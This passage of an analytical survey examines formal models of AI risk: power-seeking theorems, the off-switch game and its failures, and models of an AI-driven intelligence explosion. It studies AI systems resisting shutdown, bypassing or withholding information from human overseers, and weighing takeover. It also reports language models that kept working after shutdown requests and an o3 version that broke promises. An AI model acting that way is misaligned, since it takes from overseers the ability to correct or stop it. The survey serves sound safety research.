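This is a test in Levins's sense, and the conclusion fails it. Thorstad gives defenders a dilemma. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, developers can easily remedy the threat by building a Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see hardly any difference between one way of counting sheep and another, they have given up counting states, so the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer supports their conclusion.

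The second reply seems right, and it defeats the counting argument. But it also suggests a better reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. An agent whose goal is to deliver parcels delivers none while it is switched off or counting sheep, so it has a reason to avoid both, however many states each contains. That reason comes from a goal about the outside world that the agent can advance by staying switched on.

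### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that even if the theorem did establish that agents avoid shutdown, it would support the wrong premise, because an agent that wants to stay switched on need not want to rule anyone. In this model, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent can seek it in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they call this a conjecture and acknowledge that they have no formal account of when seeking power takes it away from others.

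Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses an example to show that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Such competition is likely between humans and an AI system with a badly chosen goal, but the threat model then needs a separate reason to expect that goal.

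Avoiding shutdown still matters in such a model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that people never switch off their robot. If robots with bad goals successfully resisted shutdown, that assumption would be true, and people would lose their simplest remedy. So if the theorem applied to real systems, it could explain why a disaster continues, but not why it begins.

### Do permutations predict what training produces?

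Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more dangerous. Permutations would matter if training picked goals more or less at random, but developers try hard to prevent that. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one without bad incentives to seek power.

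Thorstad thinks that training on enormous amounts of human text makes wildly wrong goals unlikely. To illustrate this, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that it can recognise the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how a system acts. For instance, Højmark and colleagues' version of o3 made promises and then broke them.

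*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) adds training to the mathematics. Training rewards rule out some goals, but many others, called the training-compatible set, fit the rewards equally well. The paper argues that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, if a delivery robot never encountered shutdown, A or B in training, its training rewards don't determine how it ranks them. All six orderings in the table therefore remain possible, and four of them favour staying on.

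This answers part of the objection, since the count now covers only goals that training has left open. However, Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that the result comes from analysis, not an experiment, and assumes that the trained agent acquires some goal consistent with its training. The count also treats the remaining goals as about equally likely. If the robot had learned from other cases to stop whenever people asked, it would probably carry that habit into the new situation, and the six permutations would no longer be equally plausible. Experiments are needed to find out how trained systems carry their goals into new situations.

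### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption Thorstad rejects, that an agent's desires are random. On this assumption, we have no reason to expect the agent to prefer any one outcome to another, it is as likely to value an outcome more than average as less, and its desire for one outcome tells us nothing about its desire for others. Gallow asks which choices such an agent is more likely to make.

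In a one-off choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the options are disempowering humanity and calculating pi. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases in what the agent chooses.

The first bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, and two others each lead to one of four equally likely outcomes. If the strengths of the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, the certain option is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low, and the option is less often the best. It is hard to see how this makes a takeover more likely, because the result of attacking humanity would depend on how people responded.

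The second bias is towards keeping the same desires. An agent can keep its desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. It therefore compares three outcomes: *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, and *a* with new ones. If it is equally likely to prefer any of them, it changes its desires only one time in three, for the same reason that the agent in the table chose shutdown one time in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further than Gallow and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

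The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a host offers a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is the agent's favourite one time in ten, so the agent waits the other nine times.

Gallow's result sounds like Turner and colleagues', but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or intelligence. In one game, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a random agent that commits to a plan at the start will probably play roulette. Staying alive keeps options open in Pac-Man, but in this game the choice that keeps more options open may kill the agent. A theorem about keeping options open therefore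 supports a claim about survival only when keeping options open also helps the agent survive.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People picking a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so 500,000,000 is more likely to be picked than most, but hardly anyone picks it. Killing off humanity might not keep more options open for an agent, since people tend to force decisions on it and a world without them might present fewer decisions. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

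### Power as a partial ranking

Tarsney rebuilds the argument without the Markov decision process. An agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function can rank the outcomes in any way. At each point it can bring about any of a set of "lotteries", which are probability distributions over outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

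Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and asks what an agent with random goals would choose. Goals are random if swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

| Position 1 has more power than position 2 if... | A random agent is... |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery that position 2 offers, and more | more likely to choose position 1 |
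| it also improves on position 2's lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose position 1 |
| it offers them all and more once some outcomes have swapped names | at least as likely to choose position 1 |
| it improves on them in every direction once some outcomes have swapped names | more likely to choose position 1 |

The definitions in the first two rows avoid much of the trouble with Turner and colleagues' count. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. A surviving agent can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Survival therefore gives it more power, however many states represent shutdown. But if the agent must choose between entering Dreamland for good and staying out for good, each option offers outcomes that the other lacks, so these definitions rank neither option higher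 and make no prediction.

The result in the second row doesn't assume random goals either. An agent that can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other can always do better by its own preferences, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Thorstad's objection about permutations doesn't apply to this result.

Gallow objects that results like this are trivial. Any ability an agent can gain without giving anything up is worth having, including the ability to dance the Macarena, but nobody predicts that robots will dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that the results also have consequences for power that requires a sacrifice, because an agent will accept some small risk to reach a position that improves on another in every direction.

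How much risk an agent will accept to gain power depends on what it already has. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and near-absolute power would be worth 0.99. If its prospects without power are worth 0.3, it gains by attempting a takeover whenever the chance of success is above about 30%, even if failure brings the worst outcome. If its prospects without power are worth 0.95, the chance must be above about 96%. A system that can expect to get most of what it wants by cooperating therefore has little reason to attempt a takeover.

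Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the definitions often leave such choices unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could track useful power regardless of the agent's goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is satisfied with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

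The gap closes as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty does well whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts much more about a system with a real chance of near-absolute power than about one among many in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face opponents and seeking power is risky. How much convergence predicts therefore depends heavily on how far ahead of everyone else a single AI system could get, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

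### Human override as a cost

Clark's *The Veto Variable*, from August 2026, tries to avoid assuming any distribution over goals. People who can override an agent may stop it before it finishes. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody overrides it and 40 if somebody does, and the chance of an override is 10%. It then expects 94 units, 6 fewer than if nobody could override it. The loss exists for any goal that an override would set back.

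Clark uses this to reply to Gallow that, although random desires may produce no bias towards survival, a goal that takes time is by its nature harder to achieve if the agent stops too early. Clark concedes Gallow's other point, that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size. The agent might remove the people who can override it, influence them, make itself indispensable or simply comply, whichever is easiest. An employee with a favourite project also does better if the manager never cancels projects, but most employees respond by doing good work.

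The more original part concerns agents whose goals include human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to destroy people, but it may still have a reason to make sure they never use their veto. Only a few people have the power to override it, so if its goal adds up welfare across a whole population, harming those few hardly affects the total. People could stay healthy and keep their formal authority while losing all practical control. The theorems about shutdown don't cover this danger, because in them an agent is either on or off.

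Clark's result depends on the agent treating its goal as settled and seeing no value in correction, so the agent must also believe that people wouldn't catch its mistakes in pursuing the goal. An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer to let a human decide whether to switch it off. Clark says it is contested how common settled goals are. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that can't rank some outcomes against others. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing AI systems this way so that they accept shutdown.

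### Harmless and essential assumptions

Several idealisations in these models matter little. Tarsney's trees contain no discounted rewards, and survival is still favoured when doing nothing remains an option. The original tendency doesn't require perfect optimisation either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, which people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing their settings. This makes the result much more relevant to trained systems, but it is still based on counting possible settings, so it doesn't establish which ones training will select.

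Other assumptions carry the conclusion, and which ones depends on how strong the conclusion is.

| Conclusion | Essential assumptions |
|---|---|
| Most permutations of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown | Shutdown is one end state and staying on leads to several |
| A trained agent will probably avoid shutdown | Training leaves its ranking of shutdown open, or gives it a goal that shutdown would set back and no strong reason to accept being stopped |
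| An agent will try to take control from humanity | Its goals conflict with people's, control is worth the cost and risk to it, and it doesn't care enough about the harm |

The last row also raises the question of whether one goal governs everything the agent does. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios usually assume one does, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and no separate part of the mind that contains their values. Humans may be a poor guide to AI systems, which developers train in quite different ways. An agent with many aims can also behave like a utility maximiser if its choices are consistent enough, and the theorems would then apply to it. But its other aims may make a takeover unattractive, just as a person's other aims can stop them from robbing a bank when they need money.

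Evidence about real systems is much more limited than the mathematics. According to Clark, researchers have proved or measured power-seeking for optimal policies, for goals that fit an agent's training, and in small simulated grids, but whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable remains an open question. The version of o3 that broke its promises gained no lasting control by doing so. A more direct test would offer a system more access than its task requires, attach a penalty or risk to taking it, and vary both the task and the penalty. If the system took the extra access across many unrelated tasks, even when doing so reduced its performance, that would be evidence of convergence in real systems, which counting permutations cannot provide.

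## The off-switch game: a model that predicts safety

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, shutdown is one end state among many, and most goals favour one of the others. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by changing what the agent knows about its goal. Their robot is designed to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. They proved that it will let her switch it off if she is rational and knows what she wants.

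Because this theorem predicts safety, a false assumption in it could lead someone to build a dangerous machine.

### The game and its proof

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. The payoff is *U*.
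- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting. She then either allows the action, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is the human's utility.

A rational human allows the action unless *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0, and neither of the other options can be worth more than that. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

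E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

so deferring is never worse than the better of acting and switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. The difference of 2 is the average loss the human prevents.

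The proof works only if the human's decision depends on *U*, because only then is the human's use of the switch evidence that the action is bad. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, the shutdowns would provide no such evidence. Waiting would be worth 0.2, and the robot would do better to act.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

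2.4(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2.4 − 4.4*q*

This falls below 0.4, the value of acting, once *q* exceeds about 0.45. The robot in the example will therefore defer to someone who does only slightly better than a coin toss.

However, the robot is this tolerant only because it is so unsure. The table keeps the payoffs at +4 and −5 and varies the robot's confidence.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot acts |
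|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 3.991 | 3.996 | 0.12% |

The robot defers in every row if the human never errs, but it ignores her in the last two rows if she errs 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied human error. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. In their model, the human is most likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* makes her choices more random. With *β* = 2, she allows the action worth +4 about 88% of the time and the one worth −5 about 8% of the time, so deferring is still worth 1.96.

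If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to defer is

Δ = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

*S* measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from deferring when it is unsure and her choices track the action's value, but it loses when she overrules a good guess at random. Cartwright complained that modellers outside physics rarely have a rule for combining causes. This formula provides one, but only for these two causes and under these assumptions.

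Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A robot with the wrong beliefs

The proof uses the robot's own beliefs to calculate the value of deferring. If those beliefs are wrong, a choice that is rational given them can still be bad for people.

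Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 99%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts without asking, and people get 0.4 on average instead of the 2.18 they would get if it deferred. If it did ask and the human said no, it would conclude that there was about an 84% chance she had made a mistake.

Neth (2025) makes this objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with the example of an assistant that is 90% sure its user will like an expensive hotel. The assistant stops asking her once it expects her answers to mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answers can mislead it if it mishears, or if she lies or deceives herself. The game seemed attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down a correct reward function. Neth argues that if answers can mislead, designers need to give the assistant a suitable prior (its initial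 beliefs about what people want), which is presumably just as hard.

A robot can also have an error that no instruction corrects. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the −50 as +54. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about the human's preferences, and it ignores an off switch for the same reason. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 per case. No outcome is worth more than 2, so people are better off without the robot.

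Carey then adds code that forces the robot to stop on command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But when Carey adds a route that bypasses the point where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

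CIRL in Carey's title stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider framework in which a robot learns a human's goals from her behaviour. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though it grants that some are more fragile than others. That is true, but people want an off switch for cases where something else has gone wrong, and in Carey's game one sign error both produces the bad plan and disables the safeguard.

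### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. A robot with better sensors, or one that has read a million lines of code, will often know things the human doesn't.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

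| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So under the best policy, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

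Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. If she knows only part of it, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to ask about only one of two types of code. She can then infer the type from being asked and combine that with the version number.

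Here the assistant bypasses the human for her own good, as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what she wants, in which case a policy that maximises it by avoiding her veto is worrying. A simple remedy in this example is to let the assistant say "legacy" or "modern" before she decides. It can then always defer, and the value rises to 2. In their model, communication always works as a remedy if the assistant can tell her everything it knows, but they show that a limited channel can make it defer less.

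Withheld information does more damage in an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026). A warehouse robot plans to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which makes the plan worth −840 on average to the operator. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values a safe retrieval at 430, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change the outcome, so the robot goes ahead.

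If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question would warn her and she could prevent the accident. Tong shows that the operator may also learn this over repeated rounds. Some of the danger comes from Tong's simplifications, since the robot can't switch itself off or describe what it has seen. But the example shows that the power to say no protects a human only if she knows when to use it.

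### Costs and later rounds

The original game also ends after one decision and assumes that asking the human takes none of her time or attention. In the table of confidence levels, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.05 by deferring to a perfect human, so it acts without asking if a question would take time and attention worth more than 0.05 to her.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that in a longer game, a robot that stays on can keep learning and acting. Suppose the robot in the first example would later do work worth 6 if it stayed on. The bad action followed by that work is worth 1, which is better than shutdown, but a human who considers only the immediate action will still press the switch. Leaving out the later work that follows a good action, which adds the same amount to both options, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and acting is worth 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so the robot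 acts. If the human also counted the later work, she would leave the robot on, and it would lose nothing by deferring. A longer game therefore weakens the result when the human is more short-sighted than the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

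### Other decision theories

Neth also questions whether an AI system would reason like the robot in the game. That robot maximises expected utility, and the argument that learning is always worthwhile also requires it to be certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes or allow vague probabilities, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to learn something because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real systems can at best approximate it.

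These doubts have little force against the original game. Deferring to a perfect human gives 4 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, while acting without deferring gives 4 and −5. Deferring never does worse, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to refuse it. The human's decision also takes effect automatically, so the robot doesn't have to update its beliefs correctly.

The choice of decision theory starts to matter once the human can make mistakes. A robot that considers only the worst case would then switch itself off, which is safe but useless, because both acting and deferring could lead to −5. If stopping were the most dangerous outcome, as it might be for a car on a motorway, the same robot could disable its switch instead. Testing each assumption separately would miss this, because unusual decision theories do no harm when the human is perfect.

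Neth concludes that strong safety guarantees for AI systems require strong assumptions that real agents may never satisfy, and that weakening those assumptions to cover more agents leaves little guaranteed. Neth argues that misleading signals are common and that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, but doesn't calculate how often such failures would occur in real systems.

### One incentive or a design for safe AI?

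Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated much of this. They compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many complicated situations, and describe it as "intended to be as simple as possible". They leave costs, additional people and uncertainty about the robot's plans to future work. On this defence, the game is a Galilean idealisation that isolates one incentive, not a full design.

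The defence supports the modest conclusion that uncertainty about what people want gives a robot that shares their goals a reason to defer to them. That reason remains when the human errs or asking has a downside, although other considerations may outweigh it. The defence doesn't support the stronger conclusion that such a robot will always let people switch it off. According to Neth, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, regards the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", and the omitted factors matter a great deal for that purpose.

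In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the central idea without relying on the exact game. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to stay on but prefer to stop once somebody asks, because an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. In a theorem by Thornley, an agent that expects better results from staying on reliably prevents people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the request may change what the agent expects.

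Uncertainty about its goal will lead a robot to accept shutdown only if the robot cares about what people want. "The Off-Switch Game" assumes this from the start, and its result depends on this assumption more than on any other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is certain of its incomplete proxy, so it would learn from a shutdown request only that somebody was about to interrupt it. The game therefore explains why a robot with the right goal and doubts about its details would accept correction, but not how to give a robot that goal.

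It is also doubtful that present AI systems resemble the game's robot. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) and other studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models usually obey clear shutdown instructions, but some keep working, at rates that depend heavily on the model, the task and the wording. Developers don't give a language model an explicit probability distribution over its user's utility, and Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind these models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) may be a closer comparison. It includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI learns from rewards when to defer.

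In tests by Biyani and colleagues, some language models verified that a shutdown request was genuine but kept working, explaining that they hadn't finished. The robot in the off-switch game would have taken the same request as evidence that it shouldn't finish the work.

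## Models of AI speeding up AI research

In Tarsney's analysis, an AI system has the strongest incentive to seek power when it could get far ahead of everyone else. The most discussed route to such a lead is an intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses the term for a rapid increase in AI capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. Each improvement would make the AI systems better at research, so they would find the next improvement sooner.

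An intelligence explosion could be dangerous because safety testing, regulation and alignment research all take time, and years of AI progress might happen in only months. It might also turn a company's or AI system's small lead into an overwhelming one.

Most of the recent models are about a software explosion, in which algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays the same. Chip factories take years to build, so very sudden progress would have to come mainly from software. Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

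### The growth equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation that is typical of this literature:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

- *A* is the quality of algorithms, meaning how much useful work AI systems get out of each chip.
- *F* is research effort.
- *φ* says whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. If it is below 1, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.
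- *λ* is at most 1. A value below 1 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the results, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *θ* is a constant.

The feedback comes from assuming that AI systems can do everything a human AI researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of these systems, so research labour grows in proportion to *A*. If labour is the only input to research, *F* also grows in proportion to *A*, and d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(*φ* + *λ*). The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*φ* + *λ* − 1), which rises over time if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1.

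Many writers state this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*). If research effort grows steadily by 1% a year, algorithms eventually improve by about *r*% a year. When AI does the research, those improvements add to research effort, so the percentage rate of improvement rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1. In the table, *φ* is 0.5 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

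| *λ* | *r* | Length of the first three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12, 12.9, 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 12, 10.1, 8.5 |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill have since found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though from limited data. Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI also thought *r* could exceed 1, but Whitfill and Wu call the evidence in that work imperfect and mixed.

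Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the standard example, doubling the density of computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The equation already allows for this, since a *φ* below 1 means that ideas get harder to find, and *r* still reaches 1.5 in the table. The disagreement is therefore about the size of *r*, which nobody has measured in a period when AI systems did the research. Thorstad's other objections are that research runs into bottlenecks and that physics limits growth, and this simple version leaves out both factors.

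### Can labour replace computing power?

AI researchers test their ideas by training experimental models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

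To include it, modellers make research effort depend on both labour, *L*, and computing power for research, *K*. A common choice is a constant-elasticity function, which with equal weights is

*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Taxis and taxi drivers have a low elasticity, because extra drivers are useless once every taxi is on the road. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table holds computing power at 1 and shows research effort as labour rises.

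| Labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.8 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A thousandfold increase in labour can double research effort or multiply it by 266, depending on one parameter that the simple version of the model omits.

Whitfill and Wu worked out how this affects the condition for an explosion, which they define as explosive growth in *A* with computing power fixed. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is still *φ* + *λ* > 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights the condition is *φ* + *λ*/2 > 1. If *σ* is below 1, effort has a ceiling, so the condition is *φ* > 1. They find *φ* > 1 implausible, because human researchers would then produce an explosion without help from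 AI.

In the last row of the earlier table, *φ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.75. The relevant sum is 1.25 when *σ* is above 1, which gives an explosion, and 0.875 when *σ* is 1, which doesn't. With equal weights, an explosion at *σ* = 1 requires *r* > 2. If Ho and Whitfill's estimates measure the return to all research inputs together, even their highest figure of 1.9 is too low. The conclusion fails Levins's test because a plausible change to one structural assumption reverses it.

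The reversal applies to growth that accelerates without limit, though, and a threat model may need much less than that. At *σ* = 0.8, a thousandfold increase in labour still multiplies effort by 8.3. With *λ* = 0.75, algorithms then improve about five times as fast, other things being equal. Whitfill and Wu's definition excludes this case, but a regulator would still have only about a fifth of the expected time to respond.

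The table also assumes that labour and computing power start out in balance. If labour is scarcer, adding labour helps more. For example, if *σ* is 0.5 and labour starts at 0.1 while computing power is 1, raising labour a thousandfold multiplies effort by about 11, whereas from a balanced start it only doubles effort. Labour could realistically be the scarcer input, because AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than their staff. It is therefore fair to criticise any argument that derives a low ceiling from the elasticity alone.

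### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If it substitutes easily for labour, companies should have bought a lot more of it per employee. If it doesn't, the amount per employee should have changed little.

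They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means that when a company's wages double relative to the price of computing power, it uses about six times as much computing power per employee. A software explosion would be plausible at that value of *σ*.

Their alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Researchers may need large experiments to learn about the largest AI models, and those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

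So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions. The second estimate relies heavily on one news report about how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied the report's ratio of one to three between research and training to every company and year, so the number of large experiments a company could run is constant throughout their data. This makes it very hard to see how companies would trade experiments for staff, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate relies less heavily on the same assumption, but it ignores the growing size of experiments, which is the main reason for expecting a bottleneck.

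Better researchers might also need fewer or smaller experiments, because they choose and design them more carefully. This works less well if an idea's benefit appears only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Some of the past gains credited to better software would then have come from larger training runs, and such gains would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

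### Other inputs that the equation leaves out

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds inputs to a model of this kind, including data and the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. A shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback.

Data may matter more than most growth models imply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this also holds for large models, how much AI can speed up AI research depends partly on whether AI systems can improve data. They could do some of that with software alone, by filtering or writing text, but some data can only come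 from new laboratory experiments.

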